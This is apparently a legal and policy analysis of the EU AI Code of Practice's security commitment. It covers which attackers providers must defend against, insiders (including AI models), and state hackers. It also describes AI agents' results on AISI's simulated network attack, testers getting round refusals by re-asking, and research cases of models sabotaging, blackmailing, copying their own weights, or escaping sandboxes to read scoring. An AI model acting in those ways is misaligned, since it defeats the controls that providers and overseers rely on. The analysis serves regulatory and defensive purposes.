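This matters more after a breach than when a company is planning its defences. When planning, the company can assume its attackers are ten professionals for hire and ignore who hired them. After a breach, it has an incentive to say that a state must have been behind the attack, because failing to stop a state operation is easier to excuse if the Security Goal never mentioned states. The literal reading removes part of that excuse. It also gives a sensible result as long as the client supplies only money. If the client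 also supplies intercepted phone calls or a secret flaw from a government stockpile, the operation is stronger than ten professionals with EUR 1 million, whoever pays for it.

### An extortion group that reached Microsoft's source code

Microsoft confirmed in 2022 that Lapsus$, a group that steals data and demands money for it, had taken some of Microsoft's source code. RAND lists the breach as an example of attackers getting in despite heavy security spending. In 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers had taken part in the group's attacks.

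Under the definition, an operation need only be "roughly comparable to" one by ten professionals, and stealing source code from Microsoft is the sort of result one would expect from professionals. A provider could argue that Lapsus$ was weaker than the class because teenagers are not "experienced, professional individuals", but the attackers' results are better evidence of their strength than their ages or job histories.

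The definition describes attackers by their people, time and money, but most victims only have evidence of what the attackers did, such as logs and missing files. They can rarely tell how many people were involved, let alone how much they spent. A provider that wants to show the AI Office that it can stop this class will therefore have to translate those resources into techniques, such as bribing an employee or using an unknown flaw, and test its defences against them. RAND did this with its scores, which is probably the most useful thing a Signatory can take from OC3.

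The Lapsus$ case is limited evidence about AI companies. The group took source code, which is far smaller than a leading model's weights. A company that follows RAND's benchmark for SL2 also keeps all copies of its weights on a limited number of monitored, access-controlled systems, which should make them harder to reach. If a group like this bribes an employee for a login, the attack involves two classes of attacker, outsiders and an insider, and a provider that has prepared for each separately may still miss the combination.

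### What AI agents can already do in a simulated attack

The number of people and months an attack takes is a good measure of it only while people do most of the work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network to find out how much of an attack a model can carry out alone. The network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

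In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete run, by Anthropic's Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed two attempts in ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 completed three attempts in ten and that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed more. AISI then tested models whose weights anyone can download and published the results in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

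| Model | When reported | Result on the 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | No complete run; 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 runs complete; 22 steps on average |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 runs complete |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 runs complete |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | July 2026 | Kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled |

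With only ten runs, six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 26 and 88 percent, and the difference between two and three successes for GPT-5.5 could easily be luck. The jump from no complete runs to several is more convincing. The newer Mythos Preview also completed three of ten runs on a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before.

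The simulation is easier than a real attack on an AI company. The model begins with access to the network, while the Code's attackers first have to get in. The simulated network has no defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. A Signatory that follows Appendix 4 has intrusion detection software on all its networks and devices and a security team that responds to alerts. AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

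The task is also small compared with the effort the Code uses as its standard. Ten people working 160 hours a month for six months put in 9,600 hours, 480 times as long as the simulated attack. A model that finishes the simulation has not replaced the ten professionals, but it could take over many of their shorter jobs, and several copies can work at the same time.

### How cheap the agents are

AISI estimated that one run at the full limit of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also an open model, cost $1.19 but did worse than an older Claude model on the simulated attack.

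At the EUR 16,700 a month worked out above, 20 hours of a professional's time cost about EUR 2,100. That is around 25 times the price of a run with Opus 4.6, and the whole EUR 1 million would pay for more than 11,000 such runs. The comparison is too favourable to the model, because Opus 4.6 completed only half the steps on average and AISI gave no price for the models that finished. But an attacker who can try thousands of times does not need a high success rate, at least until someone notices the attempts. The group described in the Code can now buy far more attempts with its budget than it could when RAND wrote its definitions.

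An attacker who uses a company's online service also risks detection, because the company can monitor requests and block accounts, whereas an attacker who runs a downloaded model avoids this risk. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got round the refusals by asking again. AISI found that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It warned that this did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

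### Whether the definition adapts to AI agents

Suppose three people and a large number of AI agents carry out an attack that would otherwise take ten professionals half a year. The words "roughly comparable to" support including this group in the class, because the definition compares the operation with one by ten people and does not require ten people to take part. The glossary also does not mention tools, which further supports including the group. Counting only the people involved would exclude it. If such groups are included, the standard of attack stays the same, but many more groups can reach it.

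The same words cause trouble when the attackers really are ten professionals. If AI agents double what they can do, their operation becomes comparable to one by twenty people, and a provider could claim that it no longer falls within the class. The provider's promise would then cover only ten professionals working as they did before AI agents, a group that hardly exists any more. A more sensible reading is that the class covers ten people with whatever tools professionals currently use and the budget can buy. The attackers in the class then become more capable as the tools improve.

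The Code leans towards this reading but does not settle the matter. Its recital on interpretation gives the rapid pace of AI development as a reason to read the text in light of its aim of controlling systemic risks. A definition that stayed fixed at what people can do without AI would serve that aim badly. But the recital gives no number, so a provider and the AI Office could agree on the principle and still disagree about how capable ten professionals with AI agents are in a given month.

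It is unclear whether the Code's definition of outside attackers covers an AI agent that attacks with nobody directing it. That definition mentions only "non-state actors", while the definition of insiders explicitly includes AI models and AI systems. A lawyer could argue that the drafters therefore left AI out of the first definition on purpose. But covering such agents fits the Code's purpose, because an agent can use a stolen password as well as a person can.

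Other provisions can adapt where the definition does not. The instruction in Measure 6.1 to consider current and expected capabilities applies to the provider's own models. It therefore covers a provider whose model could help a small group break into companies, including the provider itself, but it does not directly cover a rival's hacking tool. An AI-assisted group too strong for the numerical class can also be one of the "other expected threat actors", and AISI's published results make it difficult for a provider to say that it did not expect such a group.

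A provider must update its Model Report if developments suggest that its risk assessment is materially inaccurate, and a sharp improvement in attackers' tools could be such a development. The AI Office can also issue guidance that Signatories must follow when they interpret the Code.

Changing the numbers themselves would require revising the Code. The experts who led the drafting recommended in their statement on the chapter that the Commission review it regularly, for instance every two years, and allow emergency updates only in very rare cases. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, the length would grow about 34-fold in the two years between reviews, though AISI does not claim the pace will continue.

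## Insiders, including AI models and accidental leaks

The Code specifies a head count, time span and budget for outside attackers, but gives no numbers for insiders. Its glossary defines "insider threats" as hostile operations by humans, AI models or AI systems "with access to sensitive organisational resources", as well as accidental leaks of a model. Its examples of hostile insiders are senior managers, senior researchers, other disgruntled employees, industrial spies who "have infiltrated their target", and a model that copies itself out of the company.

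The definition combines four problems that have little in common except that they start inside the company.

| Part of the Code's definition | Is anyone hostile? | Where RAND puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, up to senior management | Yes | OC3, with criminal hacking groups |
| Spies who have got themselves hired | Yes | Likely infeasible for OC3, feasible for OC4 and OC5 |
| AI models and AI systems | The Code assumes so | RAND does not count them as insiders |
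| Accidental leaks | No | Outside the five classes, which cover only attacks |

RAND includes insiders in OC3, but its experts thought an OC3 group would probably fail to get its own agent hired. The Code counts planted spies as insiders, a class every Signatory must name, so that class includes people RAND would mainly expect a state to send.

The Code also does not apply to insiders the two limits it sets for outsiders, the EUR 1 million ceiling and the restriction to non-state actors. A ceiling would make little sense for insiders because they need so little money. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device, and an employee can plug one in.

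The Code also omits the word "authorised" and refers only to "access". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes US government definitions under which an insider is someone who does harm through authorised access. Read literally, the Code makes any hacker who breaks in an insider, and the budget ceiling no longer applies to him. The drafters can hardly have meant this, since they describe outside attackers as lacking access only at the start. A more sensible reading counts only access that the company has given, such as a job, a contract or, for a model, a place on the company's computers.

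### Which insiders the drafters had in mind

Appendix 4.4 of the Code sets four objectives against insiders:

- Protect the weights from hostile people who try to get work at the company, through background checks.
- Make staff aware of the risk, through training on how to recognise and report insiders.
- Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out, through sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach).
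- Reduce the risk of sabotage to a model's training and use, by checking training data for signs of tampering.

The Code's insider provisions are evidently aimed at planted spies, saboteurs and AI models. The appendix goes slightly beyond the glossary, whose examples do not include sabotage. None of the four objectives deals with accidental leaks.

### Staff and senior managers

RAND's experts disagreed about many kinds of attack but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. The difficult word in the Code is "hostile". The American definitions cover people who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", including through carelessness, while the Code covers carelessness only where it leads to an accidental leak of a model.

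Suppose an engineer copies the weights to his own laptop to work at the weekend. A provider could argue that this is neither a hostile operation, because he means no harm, nor an accident, because he copied the file on purpose, and so falls outside the definition. But the weights are now on a laptop that the company does not control. The glossary lists a model's self-exfiltration as a hostile operation whatever the model was trying to achieve, which suggests that the engineer's copying should count as one too.

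Senior managers pose a different problem because they can overrule the security team. A chief executive who secretly copies the weights for a new venture is an insider under the definition, and a company cannot rely solely on his subordinates to stop him. Measure 8.1 partly addresses this problem by calling for the board in its supervisory role, or another independent body, to oversee risk management.

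### A spy with a government behind him

The glossary's definition covers hostile humans with access, whoever pays them. It therefore includes an officer whom an intelligence service places as an engineer at a Signatory, or an engineer already working there whom the service recruits. The phrase "industrial espionage", which a provider might read as companies spying on companies, appears only in an example and does not limit the definition.

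Because every Signatory's Security Goal must cover insiders, it must also cover state operations that work through a human insider, whatever "other expected threat actors" means.

It is less clear how much of a state's support for a spy counts as part of the insider threat. On a broad reading, the whole operation counts because it runs through an insider. A company would then have to withstand everything an intelligence service can do once the service had recruited one employee. That would make the limit on which outside attackers companies must defend against rather pointless, and it fits poorly with the Code's principle of proportionality. On a narrow reading, the insider class covers what the spy does with his own access, including any equipment he carries in, while the agency's remote hackers remain outsiders.

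The narrow reading fits the structure of Measure 6.1 better, but it is hard to apply. If the agency writes a custom program and the spy runs it at his desk, the spy carries out the attack but the state supplies most of the skill. A provider that plans only for a lone employee with ordinary tools would miss this case, and the definition contains no basis for assuming ordinary tools.

Some recruits are also coerced. RAND lists extortion alongside bribery. It warns that its analysis mostly assumes the attacker is a foreign state, and expects companies to have a much harder time when a country's intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations. An engineer who hands over files because an agency has threatened his family may feel no hostility towards his employer, but the operation is still hostile and relies on his access.

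### The Linwei Ding case

Even after a trial, a jury and a judge can disagree about whether an insider meant to help a state. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and then began founding his own. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

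The pages described Google's AI chips, the systems built around them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The Justice Department's account does not mention model weights. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Such a computer would help someone train new models but would not give them an existing one. Ding had "access to sensitive organisational resources", so he fits the Code's definition of an insider. His theft fits Commitment 6 less well, because it concerns the theft of models. The background checks in Appendix 4.4 are also limited to people who might reach the weights or the systems that control access to them, and an engineer who works only on chips may have access to neither.

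Unlike ordinary theft of trade secrets, economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Ding argued before the trial that no government had sponsored him, but Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the statute does not require sponsorship, Courthouse News reported.

In August 2026 Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as finding no indication that Ding's colleagues in China "were affiliated with the government", or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in it. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme in late 2023, but according to the judge's order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the question was what he knew or intended when he copied the files, between May 2022 and April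 2023. Chhabria thought the later evidence showed only that Ding wanted to make money from the Chinese government.

The theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four other Chinese firms.

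The Code's definition does not require providers to sort insiders into state and non-state ones. A provider that had to do so would need to answer, in advance, the question on which the jury and the judge disagreed. Ding was an employee who took his employer's secrets, and he remains an insider however the appeals end. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the jury he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. That defence does not affect the classification, because the company had still lost control of them.

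The case also shows the limits of background checks at hiring. Google hired Ding in 2019, about three years before he began copying files, and a check then could not have revealed a Chinese company he only started talking to in 2022. He still worked at Google some nineteen months after the copying began. Prosecutors alleged that while he was in China, he had an intern use his Google identification card to make it seem he was at the office. A colleague with the training that Appendix 4.4 describes might have reported that.

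### Why an AI model can be an insider

AI companies increasingly use their own models as agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. An agent may write code, run experiments or manage servers, so the company gives it accounts and permissions, as it would a new employee.

Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, base their argument on American definitions under which an insider has authorised access and takes actions that can do damage, whether on purpose or not. Models in government networks now have such access, and in research settings models have shown early forms of the damaging behaviour, including sabotage, blackmail and attempts to copy their own weights. They conclude that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from staff, and that American insider programmes miss it because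 most of them define an insider as a person.

The Code has already closed that gap by naming AI models and AI systems. The comparison with staff goes too far, however, because a company can test a model thousands of times before giving it any access, which it cannot do with an employee. But it may also run hundreds of copies of the same model at once, and they would probably all share any flaw. Pistillo and colleagues also acknowledge that bad behaviour in adversarial experiments does not necessarily carry over to ordinary use.

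*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) argues from a personnel security perspective that conventional cyber security cannot solve the problem of AI insiders, although it is still needed against outside attacks on AI systems. That seems right with regard to access, since a firewall does little to stop an agent that already has a login.

The Code's glossary uses "AI model" to mean any model, including those without systemic risk. A provider must therefore consider insider threats from a small bought-in coding assistant as well as from its own most capable model. The glossary also defines exfiltration broadly enough to cover access to stored weights. On that wording, a model that opens the file of its own weights without permission has exfiltrated them, even if they never leave the provider's systems.

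### An agent that leaves its test environment

Pistillo and colleagues write that models have occasionally behaved anomalously outside research settings too. An agent can also cause serious trouble without turning against its developer. Suppose a company tests an agent's hacking skills on a simulated network, like the one AISI built, but accidentally leaves the test connected to the internet. The agent could then break into a real organisation during the exercise.

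Now suppose the company sets up the test correctly, and a second agent gets past its limits to look up how the test is scored.

Both cases differ from the glossary's example of a model that copies itself out, and the word "hostile" fits them awkwardly. The first agent isn't acting against its developer, and a human made the original mistake. The second agent does something the company did not ask for, but this is more like cheating on an exam than betraying the company.

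A provider could use this to argue that such incidents involve no insider threat. The argument is weak, because a sandbox is meant to contain an agent regardless of its goals. An agent that can escape to look at a scoring system might also escape with model weights, and judging incidents by what the agent did avoids a dispute about what it "wanted".

The Code's reporting rules do not depend on hostility either. Under Measure 9.3, a Signatory must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the exfiltration of weights. The first agent's break-in could therefore be reportable, even though the agent was only doing its exercise. Serious incidents and near misses can also be grounds for updating a Model Report, including incidents involving "a similar model". A provider may therefore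 have to reconsider its report after an incident at a competitor with a comparable agent.

### An agent that attacks another company

An agent can be an insider and an outsider at once. If it breaks out of its developer's test and into another company, it is an insider for the developer, because it runs on the developer's systems with access the developer gave it. It is an outsider for the other company, which gave it no access.

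Suppose a company's AI agents attack a Signatory with weights to protect. The agents do not fit easily among the non-state external threats, because that definition does not mention AI and the company did not order the attack. Their strength is also hard to compare with that of ten professionals. A hundred copies of an agent running nonstop for four days would put in 9,600 hours, about as many as ten people work in six months, but nobody knows how many human hours an agent's hour is worth.

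The safest approach is for a provider to list AI agents that escape another company's control among the "other expected threat actors". A provider that builds sandboxes around its own agents can hardly claim that a competitor's agent will never escape one. Listing them also spares the provider from deciding whether an agent that no human directs is an "actor".

Another company's coding agent becomes an insider when a provider gives it access to the provider's code, because the Code's glossary defines insiders by access and does not mention ownership. An outside agent might also get help from one on the inside. The Code lists "colluding" between models as a possible source of systemic risk, but its classes of attacker treat the two agents separately.

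### Leaks that nobody intended

Measure 6.1 calls for a list of threat actors, but an accidental leak has no threat actor. The drafters probably put accidental leaks under insiders because Recital 115 of the AI Act mentions them and they fit no other class. RAND's classes rank attacks, so they exclude accidents. RAND lists some common mistakes, such as keeping extra copies of data in less secure places, but only as weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

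RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

A leak can be deliberate even if the provider did not intend it. Suppose a provider shares its model weights with a university, and a researcher there deliberately posts them online. The researcher is a hostile insider because he had access and chose to leak the weights, even though he works for someone else. If the provider classifies the leak as accidental, it obscures its own failure, which was to trust outsiders with the weights without monitoring what they did.

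A true accident is more like an employee uploading the wrong file to a public website. There is no attacker whose budget or skill the provider can compare with its defences, but it can ask how many separate mistakes would have to happen before the weights leaked. Large files are slightly safer, since RAND expects files of several terabytes to be easier to monitor than small ones, but compressed or smaller versions of a model lose some of that protection.

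Commitment 6 stops applying once a model's weights are publicly available for download, so a provider that leaks its weights by mistake might claim that the Commitment has ended for that model. That would make practical sense once copies have spread widely, because guarding the original would then achieve little. But if the provider can still take the file down before anyone copies it, treating the weights as already public would remove the duty while quick action could still limit the damage.

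## Whether the Code's wording covers state-sponsored attackers

The Code covers state spies who work for the provider, because they count as insiders. It is much less clear whether it covers government hackers who attack from outside. If it does, they fall under "other expected threat actors", a category in Measure 6.1 that the drafters did not define.

On the best reading, a provider must name state attackers in its Security Goal once it should expect them, and the more capable its models are, the sooner it should expect them. Lawyers could also argue for a stricter or looser rule, and the earlier drafts contain some support for both.

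### How the wording changed between drafts

The drafters wrote four versions of the Code in about eight months. The first appeared on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of general-purpose AI code of practice* (2024) reported that this version covered safety and security in a single measure, and that the drafters asked for comments on which cybersecurity standards should apply at different tiers of risk.

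The first draft of the Code received 354 submissions, some of which called for more concrete measures. In response, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) specified a security level. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also specified a level, but the final text does not.

| Version | Attackers in the security commitment | Minimum level | State attackers |
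|---|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | "Highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", including insiders | RAND's SL3 benchmark | SL4 or above encouraged if the provider expects "state-level adversaries" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | "Well-resourced and motivated non-state-level adversaries", including human and AI insiders | RAND's SL3 "or equivalent" | Not named, but SL4 and SL5 are examples of "higher security goals" |
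| Final text, July 2025 | Non-state external threats, insider threats and "other expected threat actors" | No RAND level | Not named |

The word "expected" in the final text may well come from the second draft, in which the drafters encouraged stronger security for companies "if they expect to face attempts" at theft by states. If so, the drafters kept the condition but replaced the encouragement, which a company could ignore, with a requirement to name every attacker it expects.

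The third draft's phrase "non-state-level adversaries" also differs in meaning from "non-state actors", the term the final glossary went back to. A non-state actor does not work for a state, whereas a non-state-level adversary is most naturally someone weaker than a state, whoever they work for. Ten government hackers with a small budget fit the third draft's phrase but not the final glossary's.

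The third draft also required companies to "achieve higher security goals (e.g. RAND SL4 or SL5)" and left the details to separate measures. RAND defines those two levels by the operations of the strongest "cyber-capable institutions", which in practice means states. The draft's higher goals therefore included defending against state-strength attacks, even though it described the attackers as weaker than states.

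METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, took the higher security goals to depend on how dangerous a model is. Its *Safety and Security Framework*, an example of the risk document that AI companies have to write, sets SL3 as a minimum, "with higher security requirements for models posing greater risks". This appears to be the version based on the Code's third draft that METR mentions in its later example, also called *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which follows the final Code.

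The drafters have not clearly explained why they dropped the fixed level. Their statement on the final chapter mentions "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but does not link either to security. Two published comments on the third draft do not explain it either:

- An unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, recommends merging the security commitment with others that overlap with it. It objects to many parts of the draft, such as compulsory outside testing, but not to SL3 or to the attackers named.
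- The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, welcomed the proposal for regular updates and expected the Code to reassure buyers that products had "security mitigations in place".

The drafters may have wanted a text that would last, since a fixed reference to a 2024 report could have become outdated quickly. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) explains that technical security rules are difficult to write because security controls depend heavily on the details of each system and researchers are still unsure which attacks on AI are feasible.

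### The argument that the goal must name states

The case for including states has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A Security Goal must cover all three classes in Measure 6.1, because "including" introduces a minimum.
2. "Other expected threat actors" adds attackers who are missing from the two defined classes.
3. Government hackers who attack from outside are missing from both.
4. Providers of the most advanced models should expect such hackers.
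5. Therefore, their Security Goals must name them.

The glossary leaves little doubt about which attackers providers must defend against at a minimum. Government hackers fall into neither defined class, since one is limited to non-state actors and the other to people and AI systems with access.

The better argument that "other" includes states is that the word has no limit attached. The drafters wrote "non-state" in front of one class but not this one, and the most obvious outside attacker that "non-state" excludes is a state. A weaker argument is that "other" must include states because it would be odd for the drafters to list a class that adds nothing. The class can add something without including states, since a criminal gang that spends EUR 5 million on a theft is in neither defined class, and an AI agent that nobody directs may not be either.

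The glossary also states that the items after "including" are "indicative of further items of the set", so a company's lawyer could argue that further attackers must resemble the listed ones, and that a foreign intelligence service resembles neither a criminal gang nor a disgruntled employee. But the list already includes spies who have infiltrated the company, whoever sent them. That covers a foreign intelligence service's spies inside the company, and its hackers working from abroad are not a very different kind of attacker.

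The Code requires every measure to be read in light of its aim of controlling systemic risk. This supports the same conclusion, because a stolen model can cause harm whoever the thief works for. The Code's descriptions of weapons risks and cyber risks also cover both lowering "the barriers to entry" for malicious actors and increasing the impact they can achieve. Increased impact fits attackers who are already capable, and states are the clearest example.

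The Code's recitals also include the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. Theft by states is plausibly one of these, because only some attempts become public. But the recital applies the principle mainly to identifying risks, so it more strongly supports expecting providers to investigate the danger from states than requiring them to build defences against it.

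The requirement that the risk of theft be acceptable gives more direct support, because it covers thieves the goal leaves out. It would be strange for a company to conclude that theft by a state is one of its main remaining risks and then write a goal that does not mention states. But this is an argument about consistency, and a company could answer that the drafters meant the risk assessment to deal with states.

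### What "expected" means

Most of the dispute is about whether providers should expect state attackers. The Code does not specify who has to expect them or how likely an attack has to be to count as expected.

A provider might argue that only its own expectations count, since it writes the goal, and that it can therefore leave out states if it sincerely believes none are interested in its models. This reading would reward providers for not investigating the threat. Providers would also find it hard to stay ignorant, because Measure 3.1 requires them to gather information relevant to each systemic risk, through methods such as open-source intelligence, databases of past incidents and interviews with experts. A provider that did this properly and still had no view on state attackers would need to explain why.

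The more plausible test is what a reasonable provider would expect after gathering that information. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reads the Code in roughly this way, as asking providers to define security goals "in light of foreseeable threats". However, the drafters did not use the word "foreseeable" in Measure 6.1, although they used "reasonably foreseeable" or "reasonably foresee" in several other places, for example about risks that may soon become unacceptable. A lawyer could argue that they chose a different word here because they meant a stricter test, in which a threat must be likely and not merely foreseeable.

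If a company puts the chance of a serious state attempt on its weights at 5 percent a year, then in ordinary speech it does not expect an attack this year. But over five years the chance is about 23 percent, assuming each year is independent, and the loss of the weights would be irreversible. Security planners routinely prepare for much less likely events.

The word "other" in "other expected threat actors" suggests that the drafters considered the two defined classes expected too. For many providers, however, an attack this year by ten professionals spending several months and up to EUR 1 million is not probable. If those attackers still count as expected, "expected" must mean something closer to "worth planning for" rather than "probable".

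The AI Office could also affect what a provider expects. Under Measure 2.1, when identifying risks, providers must take into account relevant information that the AI Office or its Scientific Panel of Independent Experts has sent them or published. If the AI Office warned Signatories that a particular state was trying to steal model weights, they could hardly claim afterwards that an attack by that state was unexpected. Such a warning could settle whether the Code covers that state's attackers for the companies that received it, without any change to the Code's wording.

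### The argument that the Code leaves states out

If the drafters had wanted companies to defend against states, they could have said so by adding one word. The second draft mentioned "state-level adversaries", and the final text defines outside attackers as non-state actors, with details of their numbers, time and money. A duty to withstand intelligence services would probably be the most expensive in the chapter, and it is hard to believe that the drafters would have put it in an undefined phrase at the end of a list.

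This is a good objection, and I don't think the other side can fully answer it.

Those who read the Code as covering state-sponsored attackers can point out that excluding states would also have taken only one word, and that drafts are weak evidence of meaning because nobody signed them. They can also make their reading less demanding for providers. Measure 6.1 requires a provider to specify threat actors, and a provider can describe them by strength. A goal could cover state groups with the resources of RAND's OC4 without promising to stop the largest operations of the strongest intelligence services.

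The removal of RAND's SL3 from the Code shows little about which attackers the Code covers beyond that level. Opponents also argue that if the drafters decided against requiring even SL3, they can hardly have meant to require something like SL4 by implication. But the drafters removed the name SL3 and kept the attackers that define it, since their description of non-state external threats comes almost word for word from OC3. The change therefore gives companies more choice over how to reach the old minimum.

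Proportionality is harder to assess, because it can support either reading of the Code. Measures under the Code should be proportionate to the systemic risks, so a company whose model adds little to what is publicly available can reasonably argue that defences against an intelligence service would be excessive. *From Principles to Rules* also points out that many people in industry may lack the knowledge to deal with state attackers, which makes the burden heavier for newcomers.

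However, the drafters' own account of proportionality supports the other side. In the second and third drafts, they wanted the duties to become stricter as risks rise and where severe harm is possible but uncertain. The final recital also ties proportionality to the size of the risk. Another recital allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies, but not for large ones. For a provider whose model could help someone attack a power grid, proportionality is a reason to do more.

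The third draft's preamble also said that gaps in the Code did not absolve providers of their responsibility to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The recitals of the final chapter do not repeat this. The omission has little legal effect, because Article 55 of the AI Act still applies in full, but the sentence would have made it harder to argue that providers could ignore state attackers because the Code does not mention them.

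### Whether national security is a matter for the EU

Another objection is that a code written under an EU law should not be read as giving companies a part in national security. Protecting companies from foreign spies is traditionally the work of national security services. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State", and Article 2(3) of the AI Act does not affect the member states' powers over it.

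Measure 6.1 requires a company only to decide which attackers its own security should keep out. The objection confuses this with the work of governments, such as identifying foreign agents, expelling diplomats and retaliating against another country. The NIS2 Directive, a general EU cybersecurity law, already imposes a similar duty on organisations such as energy suppliers and hospitals. They must take an "all-hazards approach" to protecting their networks, with no exception for hazards that come from a foreign government.

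The EU's Court of Justice has also read the treaty clause narrowly. In a 2020 judgment on data retention, it held that a national measure does not fall outside EU law merely because a government adopted it to protect national security. If governments cannot rely on the clause so broadly, private companies probably cannot either.

Measure 7.7 of the Code allows a provider to redact its Model Report where national security laws require it. The drafters therefore foresaw a conflict with those laws, but they made a narrow exception for disclosure and added no similar exception to the Security Goal. A provider might have to redact what its government has told it about a foreign hacking group, but it would still have to plan for attacks by that group.

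It is harder to say whether the wording covers a provider's own government. Commitment 6 concerns "unauthorised" access, and a company that hands over weights under a valid court order has arguably authorised the access, however unwillingly. No Security Goal could sensibly promise to resist such an order. If the company rents servers in another country and the authorities there seize them, the seizure may be lawful under local law, but the company never agreed to it and has lost control of its model. Treating this as unauthorised access fits the purpose of the Code better, particularly since the company chose where to keep its weights.

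### Official guidance and published analyses

The AI Office can settle much of this through its guidance on the AI Act, because Signatories agree to interpret the chapter in accordance with that guidance. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the European Commission announced guidance on topics including what counts as a general-purpose model, who counts as a provider, and how the rules treat open-source models and models already on the market. None of the listed topics concerns attackers, although the Commission left room for others.

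In July 2025, the drafters recommended that the AI Office continually add guidance on how to comply "in light of new developments". A short note on when providers should expect state attackers would fit that recommendation. It could name the model capabilities at which the AI Office will presume that states are interested, without having to define every attacker.

Published analyses give little help on whether the Code covers state attackers. The passage on model theft in *Regulating AI Agents* covers insiders and models that copy themselves, but does not mention states. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief for the European think tank interface, describe the security duty as preventing unauthorised access to unreleased weights, without discussing who might attempt it. They do describe the dilemma behind the Code, which is that overly specific rules soon become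 obsolete while overly vague ones leave companies unsure what compliance means. The drafters made the wording on state attackers less specific as they revised the Code.

### Three conclusions about the duty

These arguments can support three different conclusions, which people on both sides tend to run together.

| Conclusion | Support in the Code | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Every provider must name state attackers | "Including" sets a minimum, and the aim is to control systemic risk | The word "expected" would add nothing |
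| A provider must name them once its models make them expected | "Expected", and the instruction to consider current and expected capabilities | The Code gives no point at which this happens |
| A provider need only consider them | The Code never mentions states, and duties must be proportionate | A required class would become optional |

Measure 6.1 requires a provider to name states if it finds that they are likely to attack. The provider's goal must be one that "specifies" the expected attackers, so considering states is not enough if the provider finds an attack likely and still leaves them out. The measure does not require every provider to name states. If it did, the word "expected" would be unnecessary, and a company could not leave states out by showing that its particular model was of no interest to a government.

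The remaining reading, a conditional duty, gives every part of the sentence an effect, but it sets no threshold for when the duty applies. Providers' Frameworks could supply one, since they already divide risks into tiers by capability. If a provider reports that its model has reached a tier at which it could seriously help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, it can hardly claim that no state would want the model. The duty may start even earlier, because a provider must consider the capabilities it expects its models to have as well as those they have now.

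The provider must consider "at least" the capabilities of its models, so it should also consider other facts that can make an attack expected. A company that runs its models for a defence ministry, or has already found a foreign intelligence service in its network, should expect state attackers even if its models are not the most capable on the market.

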